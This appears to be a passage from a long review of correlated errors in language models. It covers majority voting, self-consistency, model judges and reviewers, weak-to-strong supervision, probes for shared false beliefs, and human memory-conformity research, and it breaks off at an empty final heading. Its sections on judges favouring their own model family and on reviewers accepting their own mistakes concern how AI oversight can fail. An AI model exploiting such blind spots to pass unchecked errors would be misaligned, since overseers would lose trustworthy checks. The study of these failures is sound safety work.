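In both cases every model misses two questions and every pair of models misses one question together. This is the overlap expected by chance, so all the correlations are zero. But the all-wrong rate is zero in case A and 25% in case B. In case A a majority vote is right on only one question, even though a perfect router would be right on all four. In case B the vote is right on three questions, the most that any choice among these answers could achieve. A low all-wrong rate therefore does not guarantee that voting will work.

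Chen measured how much pairwise correlations miss, using the 67 models' results on the 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set. Chen ran simulations with a statistical model in which every language model has a hidden score on each problem and fails if the score is too low. The scores are correlated so that each pair of models fails together about as often as it did in the data. In the simulations, all 67 models failed on 2.3% of problems, or about eight out of 330. In reality, they all failed on 17, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen concludes that the whole pool fails together on some problems to a degree that no set of pairwise correlations would reveal.

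Wrong answer keys or faulty grading would produce the same pattern. Chen kept only programming problems whose published solution passed the tests, but reports no such check for the mathematics and science questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives reason to suspect the mathematics grading. Liu had one open model, Qwen3-235B, attempt each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 twelve times. It solved all but seven of them (98.6%) at least once. Even if all seven were among Chen's 330, Qwen3-235B solved at least ten of the 17 problems that every model in Chen's pool supposedly failed, and a version of it was in that pool. The best of Chen's 67 models scored 83.6%, while the most common of Qwen3-235B's twelve answers was correct on 95.2% of problems. Much of the 5.2% is therefore probably due to grading faults or answers that were cut off.

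The 12.7% all-wrong rate on science questions without answer options is also uncertain. It comes from only 18 models and depends on how the five grading models' verdicts are combined. With a majority vote, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. That number falls to three if one grader's approval is enough to count an answer as correct, and rises to 19 if all five must approve. The graders may also share errors of their own.

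Even when at least one model is right, a system still has to identify it. On a mix of easier tests with 15 models, a perfect router, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, would have been 4.4 points more accurate than the best single model. Chen built four real routers, and the most successful gained about half a point. Another used GPT-5-mini to pick a model for each question, and it always picked the model that was most accurate overall.

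### Asking the same model again

The cheapest way to take a vote is to ask one model the same question several times. The model's self-consistency is the share of its answers that match the most common one, and some systems use it as a measure of confidence.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that 53 people on a graduate course collected by asking OpenAI models each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 was consistent in 77% of cases, meaning that it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong in 48% of the consistent cases. Across all cases, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so its consistency was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right.

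Self-consistency was more informative for some other models. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 42% of the time overall but 28% of the time when it was at least 80% consistent. In a small test with ten attempts at each of 48 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 37% to 20%. The main study did not include models trained to reason at length, so its figures may not apply to the best current models.

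Some of GPT-4.1's consistency came from the order of the options. After Ding shuffled them, the model's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions tested. Some of the confident errors may be correct answers to questions with a wrong answer key.

Checking a model's answers with another company's model didn't reliably expose errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Given how often each model picked each answer letter, about five matches would be expected by chance.

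Repeated votes add little accuracy for model judges too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations above 0.94 between repeated verdicts from small Qwen3 models. For one of these models, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Five ways to count 125 votes

If a simple majority fails, a better rule for combining the votes might still recover the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five rules on yes-or-no questions. They sampled 25 answers from each of five open models, for a total of 125 votes per question. The rules were:

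- take the majority answer;
- take the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the voter expects the answer to be;
- take the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

The last rule is designed for questions that most people get wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of others to say yes. The remaining 20% say no, but they know that the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%. Only 80% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly selects it.

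The rule depends on a minority of models answering correctly and predicting that the majority will answer incorrectly. If all the models have learned the same falsehood, no such minority exists. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that their models were much better at predicting one another's answers than at judging whether their own answers were correct. None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer across the four sets of questions, and rules that improved accuracy on one set often reduced it on another.

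The surprisingly popular rule did especially badly on 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Choosing the opposite of its recommendation would have been right 80% of the time, so the rule was right about 20% of the time. The paper describes this result as a failure in one place and a large gain in another. Both descriptions make sense if the 5.7% accuracy reported for these questions is the majority vote's, because the rule would then have beaten the majority but done worse than a coin flip.

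These questions are an extreme test because the exam's makers had screened out questions that leading models could answer, so shared errors are to be expected on the rest. Another set covered events after the models' training. None of the five rules did better than chance on it, but the models may have had no useful information to combine.

The results on a third set, which tests common sense, are hard to believe. GPT-OSS-120B was right in 65% of its individual answers but only 41% of its majority votes. For both figures to be correct, at least 40% of its votes must have been right on the questions where its majority was wrong. Votes that close would often produce a different majority in a new sample. Yet when the researchers sampled again with a different amount of randomness, the majority answers on this set changed in only 1.5% of cases. The two accuracy figures may have been scored differently.

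### When a panel beats its best member

Votes disappoint partly because the models differ in quality. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. The vote was worse by 2 points on average on the easier tests and by 10 points on a harder one, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

Combining different models did help when they were of similar quality. Chen took six models that were between 74% and 86.5% accurate and compared combining three answers from different models with combining three attempts by the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across different models and 0.80 across the best model's attempts. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 points on average, and by some margin in all 60 ways Chen tried of dividing up the models' repeated answers. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2 points,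 too small to distinguish from chance.

Liu found larger gains in mathematics. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve answers to each problem, and Liu compared three ways of choosing one: by how often Qwen3-235B had given it, by a single model's score, or by a vote among four models that had each solved the problem separately. The four were Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

| Way of choosing | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | OlympiadBench (674) | MATH-500 (500) |
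|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a single model | 30.0% | 62.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-235B's most common answer | 36.7% | 65.4% | 95.2% |
| Vote among four models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 96.6% |
| Best possible choice | 56.7% | 79.1% | 98.6% |

Some of this gain may come from the three added models being better at the problems than Qwen3-235B, but Liu reports that mixed panels also did better in tests that matched the models' accuracy.

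Agreement is good evidence in mathematics partly because a problem has many possible wrong answers. All four models gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and on none of the 30 from AIME 2024. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that their models converged on the same wrong answer on 53% of the problems that several of them missed in a similar set. Shared wrong answers are still rare overall because good models miss few of these problems.

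On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, Liu's four models all chose the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time. That figure is doubtful because the panel's accuracy was only 46%, whereas Chen measured 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. A fault in how the software extracted the models' answers could explain the gap.

Labelled questions allow better ways of combining models than a plain vote. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes a system trained to choose between several models' answers, using clues such as how similar the answers are and how sound the reasoning looks. On average across four small tests, the best single model was right 55.6% of the time, a majority vote 52.2% and the trained system 60.3%. Kohli's weighting methods used only the votes, which may be why they gained so little.

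The results for judges are less encouraging without training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested panels that take the median of three or four judges' scores. No panel clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven rating tasks.

Labels can also help in choosing a panel's members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing one or two of them. In every dataset they tested, they found a swap that made the judges' departures from human opinion more varied and also raised the panel's accuracy, by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The judges they removed were in the top six, but their errors largely duplicated those of other strong judges, while the judges they added ranked 15th or lower individually. However, they searched thousands of possible panels and measured the gains on the same items they used for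 the search, so some of the improvement is probably luck. Testing the chosen panel on fresh questions would give a more reliable measure of the gain.

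## One model checking another's work

Developers more often have a single model grade, review or train another than use a panel, which can outvote one bad judge. Any falsehood that the two models share then goes undetected. Shared errors also distort the checker's scores and limit what one model can teach another.

### How shared errors distort grades

A developer without an answer key can use a strong model's answers as the key. Kim and colleagues tested this on exam answers from HELM. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, counted another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's, and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

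Suppose a judge misses 20 of 100 questions. A weaker model misses 40, including 15 that the judge also misses. A stronger model misses 10, all of which the judge also misses. Assume that when the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, the HELM average.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers that match the judge's | 55 | 80 |
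| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 9 | 6 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 86 |

On questions the judge missed, the weaker model gains nine marks for wrong answers and loses five for right ones, while the stronger model gains six and loses ten. A perfect model would score 80, and an exact copy of the judge would score 100. The weaker model's inflated score depends on shared errors. If its mistakes were independent of the judge's and spread evenly over three wrong options, it would score about 51.

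Kim and colleagues' judges never read the other models' answers. A judge that sees a good argument might accept an answer it would not have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges read 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions and mark them right or wrong without a reference answer. The researchers used the models' multiple-choice answers to the same questions to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, which they measured with CAPA.

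Qwen2.5-72B judged answers from two other models and accepted 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The judged answers were written without the options, which rarely makes questions easier, so the judge probably accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers.

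All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. The adjustment uses multiple-choice accuracy, so a model that is better at writing answers than at choosing them would look overrated. Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

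A judge may prefer its own family's answers because it is biased or because those answers are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two explanations by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Models from four families picked the better of two answers in 9,312 comparisons, and none judged its own output. Qwen answers won 62% of the time with a Qwen judge and 54% with judges from other families. Yi answers, the weakest, won 50% of the time with a Yi judge and 42% with the others. The Yi judge favored its own family no more than other families, so an analysis of that judge alone would have missed its bias.

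The advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families, and it did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for people's opinions of the answers. Familiar wording may explain part of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge per word fragment, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The order of the two answers was a much bigger problem, since swapping them changed the winner in 55% of cases. Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders to keep this from affecting the comparison between families.

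Favouritism also depends on the subject. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) cites earlier results in which Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own programming answers but did the opposite with medical ones.

### Models reviewing their own mistakes

A reviewer is useful if the answers it accepts are right more often than the answers it was given. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference the verifier gain:

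gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 percentage points. If the reviewer accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 6 points. To get the full benefit, a user has to keep asking the first model for new answers until the reviewer accepts one.

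Lu and colleagues measured this gain with 37 models on nine tests. It was largest when the reviewer came from a different model family and smallest when a model reviewed itself. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions resembled their own. Training models to reason at length made them better at reviewing other families' work but reduced the gain from reviewing their own. Models with this training already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

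Question difficulty may explain part of this pattern. A strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement than a weaker model's. Its remaining mistakes are also mostly on hard questions, where its review is likely to fail too.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, made a stricter comparison using six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model reviewed wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for differences in how lenient the reviewers were and how convincing each model's mistakes were. Every reviewer was still more likely to accept its own mistakes than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A reviewer that accepts half of other models' comparable mistakes would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

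Hiding the original answer from the reviewer did little to help. When the models answered again without seeing the original, they repeated the mistake, or made a compatible one, in 79% of cases. A narrower task worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visual detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, then look for that detail in a fresh session without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the reviewer had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones.

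A larger model from the same family may also be a poor choice of reviewer. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges on questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that an authority supports the wrong answer. With that cue, Qwen2.5-72B was 66.5% accurate, and a same-family reviewer raised its accuracy to 74%. GPT-4o was a better reviewer for three of the four kinds of cue, although the best reviewer from another family depended on the cue.

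### Weak supervisors and strong students

One model can also supervise another by training it. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor model labels examples, and a more capable student model learns from the labels. Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up to imitate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They found that the student often becomes more accurate than its supervisor. They attributed this to the student learning from the labels what the task is, then using knowledge it already has.

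Goel and colleagues proposed an additional explanation, that the supervisor has some knowledge the student lacks. They tested 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
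| Student trained on the correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the correctly trained student gets right | 89.2% |

The last row shows how well a student could do if it also learned to answer every question that only its supervisor got right. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance, since training a student on different labels will change some of its answers anyway.

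Student models gained more from supervisors whose errors differed from their own. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of that reflects how much more accurate the supervisor was than the student before training. With that accuracy gap held fixed, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. A negative correlation is expected, because a supervisor that shares a student's mistake labels it as correct, and training then reinforces it.

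Two theoretical papers support the idea that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that the gain is larger when the supervisor and student are less similar. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that a certain class of students inherit only some of their supervisor's errors, so two equally accurate supervisors can help the same student by different amounts.

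### Counting shared errors without an answer key

You usually need an answer key to measure how often two checkers share an error, but people tend to use model checkers where they have no key. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to count some shared errors without one. They tested 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. In four of these, they could pair each claim with its opposite.

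In one such pair, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second is that 61 is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

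Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs, each with one true and one false claim. Two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, they accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so without an answer key they look the same as correct ones.

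No statistic computed from unlabelled verdicts can always distinguish correct agreement from shared error. If exactly one of two claims is true, and two models both accept the first and reject the second, then both models are right if the first claim is true and wrong if it is false. Their verdicts are the same either way. Unlabelled verdicts can prove that the models share some errors, but they can't rule out that the models are wrong in nearly every case where they agree.

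For the models' text answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from models that tend to say yes to everything, and adjusting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. After this adjustment, on three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but only 2% to 11% could be certified as false using the floor. A developer who has the opposite claims can also discard contradictory answers directly, so the shared errors counted in the floor are the easiest to remove.

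Choosing a checker from another family made errors less correlated but lowered false agreement by about one percentage point at most, because only part of false agreement depends on correlation. Among families with more than one model, switching to a different family reduced that part from 4.9% to 3.8%. The part expected by chance, which depends only on the checkers' accuracy, rose from 4.9% to 5.1%.

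### Reading a model's activations

Two models that state the same falsehood might still process it differently. To look for such differences, Gorbett and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a claim is true from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then compared the probes' predictions with the models' yes-or-no answers, after an adjustment that made both methods call the same share of claims true.

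| | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes shared fewer errors than the models because they made fewer errors, and the errors they made were at least as correlated. The probes also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. The probes' shared errors were harder to find by looking for contradictions, partly because training a probe on both claims in a pair makes it more consistent.

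Activations can still help rank accepted claims for human review. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that both probes accepted. They measured it with AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector scored 0.82 on data like its training data, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

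Despite those averages, the detector did worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests on new data for the less accurate of the two kinds of probe. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 40% of the claims it flagged were false, compared with 36% of claims picked at random. A simpler method, flagging the claims on which the probes were least confident, scored 0.71 to 0.77 and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

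A detector that used both models' activations did slightly worse than one that used only the better model's. More accurate probes, which scored 0.90, worked best for finding the errors that two weak probes shared. These results come from models that gave one-word answers to fixed claims with their reasoning turned off, so they may not apply to a model that reviews another's work at length.

### What a second reviewer finds

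*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested models as reviewers of longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them in 900 sessions. The planted errors found in two sessions with the same model had a Jaccard overlap of 52% to 62%. For Claude and a model from another company, the overlap was 37% to 46%.

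| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (57%) |

Pairing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review clearly beat using two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was small enough to be due to chance, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude rather than from combining different models. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

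The two companies' models still missed many of the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31, though some of that must be because certain errors are harder to spot.

The size of the advantage over two Claude reviews is uncertain. Claude found 56 errors in its first round of reviews but only 37 and 29 in the next two, so the result depends heavily on which sessions are paired. The software that matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, so it probably missed some of what Claude found in the 20 of its 30 first-round reviews that were in English. Song also reanalysed data from an older test of error detection, where adding a second model raised the share of errors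 found by only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance.

A second model also raises false alarms. Of 1,995 findings by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models that matched no planted error, 136 appear to flag a real feature or tool as nonexistent because the reviewer had no information about it. A reviewer with older or different training data can make this mistake.

The results in Gorbett and Jana's *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also suggest that the second model's ability matters. The paper tests whether one model's uncertainty can reveal another's errors. OLMo-7B was right 39% of the time on one test and Mistral-7B 66%. Mistral's uncertainty identified OLMo's errors with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for OLMo's own uncertainty. Qwen-7B was right 59% of the time. The uncertainty of the slightly better Llama-3-8B identified Qwen's errors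 with an AUROC of only 0.63, compared with 0.82 for Qwen's own uncertainty.

### Catching a mistake that one model repeats

Asking one model the same question many times exposes guesses that vary, but a false belief that the model repeats every time looks like knowledge. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) tried to catch such mistakes by spreading the repeated questions over several models, a method they call consortium consistency. They collected about 40 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and chose the largest group. To estimate how reliable the choice was, they calculated the entropy of the groups:

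H = −Σ P(c) log P(c),

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups.

If one model gives the same wrong answer 40 times, the entropy of its answers is zero and nothing looks wrong. If a second model supplies half of the answers and usually disagrees with the first, the wrong answer may still be the most common, but the entropy is high enough for the user to see that there may be a problem. Adding a third model that agrees with the second can put the wrong answer in the minority.

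Till and colleagues used 15 models and 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge. They formed 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models. At least 92% of the teams did better than their best member with the same number of answers, both in accuracy and in telling right answers from wrong ones. The average gain in accuracy was small, at 1.3% over the best member and 3.7% over the median one. The teams' results are also far from independent, because they draw on the same 15 models and 11 tests.

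Stronger models benefited more from working in teams, which is surprising if their mistakes are also more alike. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model repeats its own mistakes more consistently than a weak one, so it gains more from another model's input. This could be true even if strong models also share more mistakes with each other. The method still fails when several models share a hallucination, because they can outvote the one model with the correct answer.

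### Errors that reviewers tend to miss

Reviewers help most where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is quick to check even if it was slow to solve. In Lu and colleagues' tests, reviewers improved results more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions. Checking a fact from memory takes much the same knowledge as stating it, so a second model that never learned the fact has little basis for checking it.

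Song's reviewers did find factual errors more often than other kinds. The table gives the share of planted errors that an average review found.

| Planted error | Claude, fresh session | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 53% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 34% |
| Unsuited to real conditions | 13% | 26% |
| Missing functionality | 19% | 21% |

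A planted error usually replaces a correct fact that the reviewing model may well have learned. A hallucination is more likely to concern something obscure, which other models may not have learned either. GPT-5.4 also has an advantage in the table because it was given the original request and Claude was not. Claude still did slightly better on code when Song also counted false alarms, while GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials.

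Neither model was good at detecting omissions. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found a similar weakness in four smaller models that judged worked solutions to maths problems. When Madiraju deleted a necessary step, the judges still passed the solution 78% to 99% of the time. Some of these verdicts are defensible, since the judges only had to decide whether the answer followed, and a reader can often fill in a missing step. The largest judge flagged 29% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step, compared with 2% of intact solutions.

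A reviewer can do better if it has something the first model lacked, even if the two are the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system in which one model makes several attempts at a long task and then reviews them. The reviewer can use disagreements between the attempts to decide what to investigate, then look up a source or redo a calculation. To find mistakes that all the attempts share, the system has a separate session challenge the claims on which they agree. It also supplies checklists, some written by people, of requirements that every attempt might have overlooked.

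## Human groups that remember together

When people recall something together, some may adopt another person's mistake as their own memory, which psychologists call memory conformity. A group also tends to recall less than its members could have recalled separately, an effect known as collaborative inhibition. But groups catch many of their members' errors. This research offers some guidance on whether to let several language models read each other's answers.

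### How one witness's mistake spreads

Three employees were in the shop where Timothy McVeigh rented the truck for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. At first, two of them thought McVeigh had come alone. The third confidently remembered a second man, and after the three had talked, the other two remembered him too. The police carried out a costly search for this accomplice. The FBI now thinks the second man was an innocent customer who rented a truck the next day. Wright, Memon and colleagues argue in *When Eyewitnesses Talk* that the police should not treat witnesses who have talked to each other as independent evidence.

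Researchers often study memory conformity by secretly showing two people different versions of the same event. Gabbert, Wright and colleagues (2012), in *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses*, describe an experiment from 2000 in which Wright, Self and Justice gave pairs of people a storybook of 21 pictures about a crime. The culprit had an accomplice in only one partner's copy. The partners remembered their own versions well and so disagreed at first. After discussing the story, most pairs agreed, and the partner who had been more confident at the start usually prevailed.

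In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed each member of a pair a video of the same crime from a different angle. Each video showed a detail that the other did not. The witnesses then took a recall test alone. Of those who had discussed the crime, 71% reported at least one detail that only their partner's video had shown. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

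The details people adopted in these two experiments were true of the version their partner saw. Someone who believes both partners saw the same thing has good reason to accept those details as facts. People's answers were wrong only as reports of what they themselves had seen.

In Roediger, Meade and Bergman (2001), a participant and a confederate (someone secretly working for the researchers) looked at six household scenes, such as a kitchen, and took turns recalling objects from them. The confederate sometimes deliberately named an object that was not there. When participants later recalled the scenes alone, they included these objects more often than people who had heard no such suggestion. The effect was stronger when they had seen each scene for 15 seconds instead of 60. It was also stronger for objects that people expect, such as a toaster in a kitchen, than for less predictable ones,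 such as oven mitts.

Huff, Davis and Meade (2013), in *The effects of initial testing on false recall and false recognition*, used the same scenes but replaced the confederate with five written lists, supposedly from earlier participants. Their 72 participants recalled 15% of the absent objects that appeared on one list, 40% of those on four lists and 6% of those on none. The researchers had chosen objects that people expect to find in such rooms, so two people could make the same mistake without any contact, as language models do.

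People don't seem to discount an unreliable partner much. In *The influences of partner accuracy and partner memory ability*, Numbers, Meade and Perga (2014) varied how many of a confederate's suggestions were false. Participants adopted errors from a partner who was always wrong about as readily as from one who was mostly accurate.

### Going along with an error and remembering it

A witness may repeat another's mistake without believing it. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants picked a culprit from a line-up alongside a confederate who chose wrongly. When the task was easy, many knowingly gave the same wrong answer if they thought the results were only for a pilot study, but they did so less often if they thought the police and courts would use them. When the task was hard, higher stakes made them conform more, because they trusted the confederate over their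 own memory.

Letting people answer in private removes most of the social pressure, but Wright and colleagues still report large conformity effects when people do so. A witness who conforms in private may believe the other person without remembering the detail, so researchers ask witnesses where each detail came from. In one experiment that Gabbert and colleagues review, people attributed about half of the details they had picked up from a partner to the pictures they had seen. In another, people identified the source correctly only 43% of the time. These figures probably overstate how many new memories formed, because someone who has to name a source may pick the original event without remembering the detail from it.

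Edelson, Sharot and colleagues tested how long such errors last in *Following the Crowd*, published in 2011. According to the Weizmann Institute, volunteers watched a documentary in small groups and took a memory test alone three days later. They later retook the test in a brain scanner, this time with answers that supposedly came from the other viewers. Some were false answers to questions the volunteer had earlier answered correctly and confidently. The volunteers adopted the false answers nearly 70% of the time.

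The researchers then told the volunteers that a computer had generated the answers at random, and tested them once more. More than half of the adopted errors disappeared, but the rest remained. Before the lasting errors, but not the temporary ones, the scans had shown more activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and social behaviour, and a stronger connection between it and the hippocampus, which helps to form memories.

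Warning people after a discussion that their partner might have misled them does not reliably undo the partner's influence. In one experiment, 28% of witnesses who were warned a week later still reported at least one false detail, compared with 32% of those who were not warned. In another experiment, a more explicit warning in the same session as the discussion worked better but did not eliminate the effect. *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* (Meade and Roediger, 2002) also found that the effect survived warnings.

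Recording a memory before any discussion may help. Gabbert and colleagues report that witnesses who filled in a detailed questionnaire soon after an event were better at resisting misleading details later. In Huff and colleagues' experiments, recalling the scenes first did not reduce the number of false objects people later recalled, but it made them less likely to say they had seen those objects. Gong and colleagues' language models also remained vulnerable to a wrong draft when they had first given their own answers.

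### What a group leaves out

Researchers test whether talking helps or hurts recall by comparing a group that talks with a nominal group, people who work alone and whose answers are pooled afterwards. Suppose three people try to remember a ten-item shopping list, and one of them recalls butter, which was not on it.

| | Items recalled | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | apples, bread, milk, rice | 4 | 0 |
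| Second person | bread, eggs, milk, tea | 4 | 0 |
| Third person | apples, eggs, soap, butter | 3 | 1 |
| Nominal group | apples, bread, eggs, milk, rice, soap, tea, butter | 7 | 1 |
| Items that at least two people recalled | apples, bread, eggs, milk | 4 | 0 |

If the same three people recalled six items together, they would do better than any of them did alone but worse than the nominal group's seven. This shortfall is called collaborative inhibition. The nominal group's list includes everything that anyone recalled, including every error. A vote would remove the butter, which is an error, but also three correct items.

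Weldon and Bellinger named the effect in 1997. In *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups* (Guynn, 2024), people studied word lists or a folktale and then recalled them alone or in groups of three. The groups recalled more than the average individual but less than nominal groups of three.

Basden and colleagues proposed an explanation in the same year, called retrieval strategy disruption. Each person has their own order for retrieving items, perhaps going through a list of cities by region. Someone who hears a partner name cities alphabetically loses track of that order and recalls fewer. The explanation predicts that the loss will disappear if the partners stop interfering with one another. The loss did disappear when Basden and colleagues gave each member a different part of the list to recall, and when they made everyone recall the list category by category.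 Other researchers removed the loss by preventing group members from seeing or hearing each other's answers.

People might also try less hard in a group, but increasing their motivation did not remove the effect. Guynn notes that other explanations remain possible. For example, hearing some items may suppress a person's memory of the others, rather than only disrupting the order in which they come to mind.

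Marion and Thorley (2016) combined 75 results from 64 studies in *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory*. They found that collaborative inhibition was robust, and that it was larger in bigger groups, among strangers, for lists without categories, and when people could speak in any order. They concluded that these patterns support the retrieval strategy disruption hypothesis.

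Estimates of the size of collaborative inhibition vary. Meta-analyses usually give the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure called d, or g when it includes a correction for small samples. A later review, *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* (2024), used 185 results from 19,492 people and found a d of 0.54 in favour of nominal groups. Adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished lowered the estimate to 0.40. At that size, about two thirds of nominal groups recall more than the average collaborating group.

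The same review reports a d of 0.75 for strangers and no clear effect for friends or couples. This breakdown needs caution because the review lists 645 groups of strangers in the published studies but only 472 in the published and unpublished studies combined. Guynn found that results differ between individual studies on whether friends do better. Some well-practiced groups do benefit from working together. In one experiment, expert pilots recalled more together than their nominal groups did.

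### Groups that catch errors

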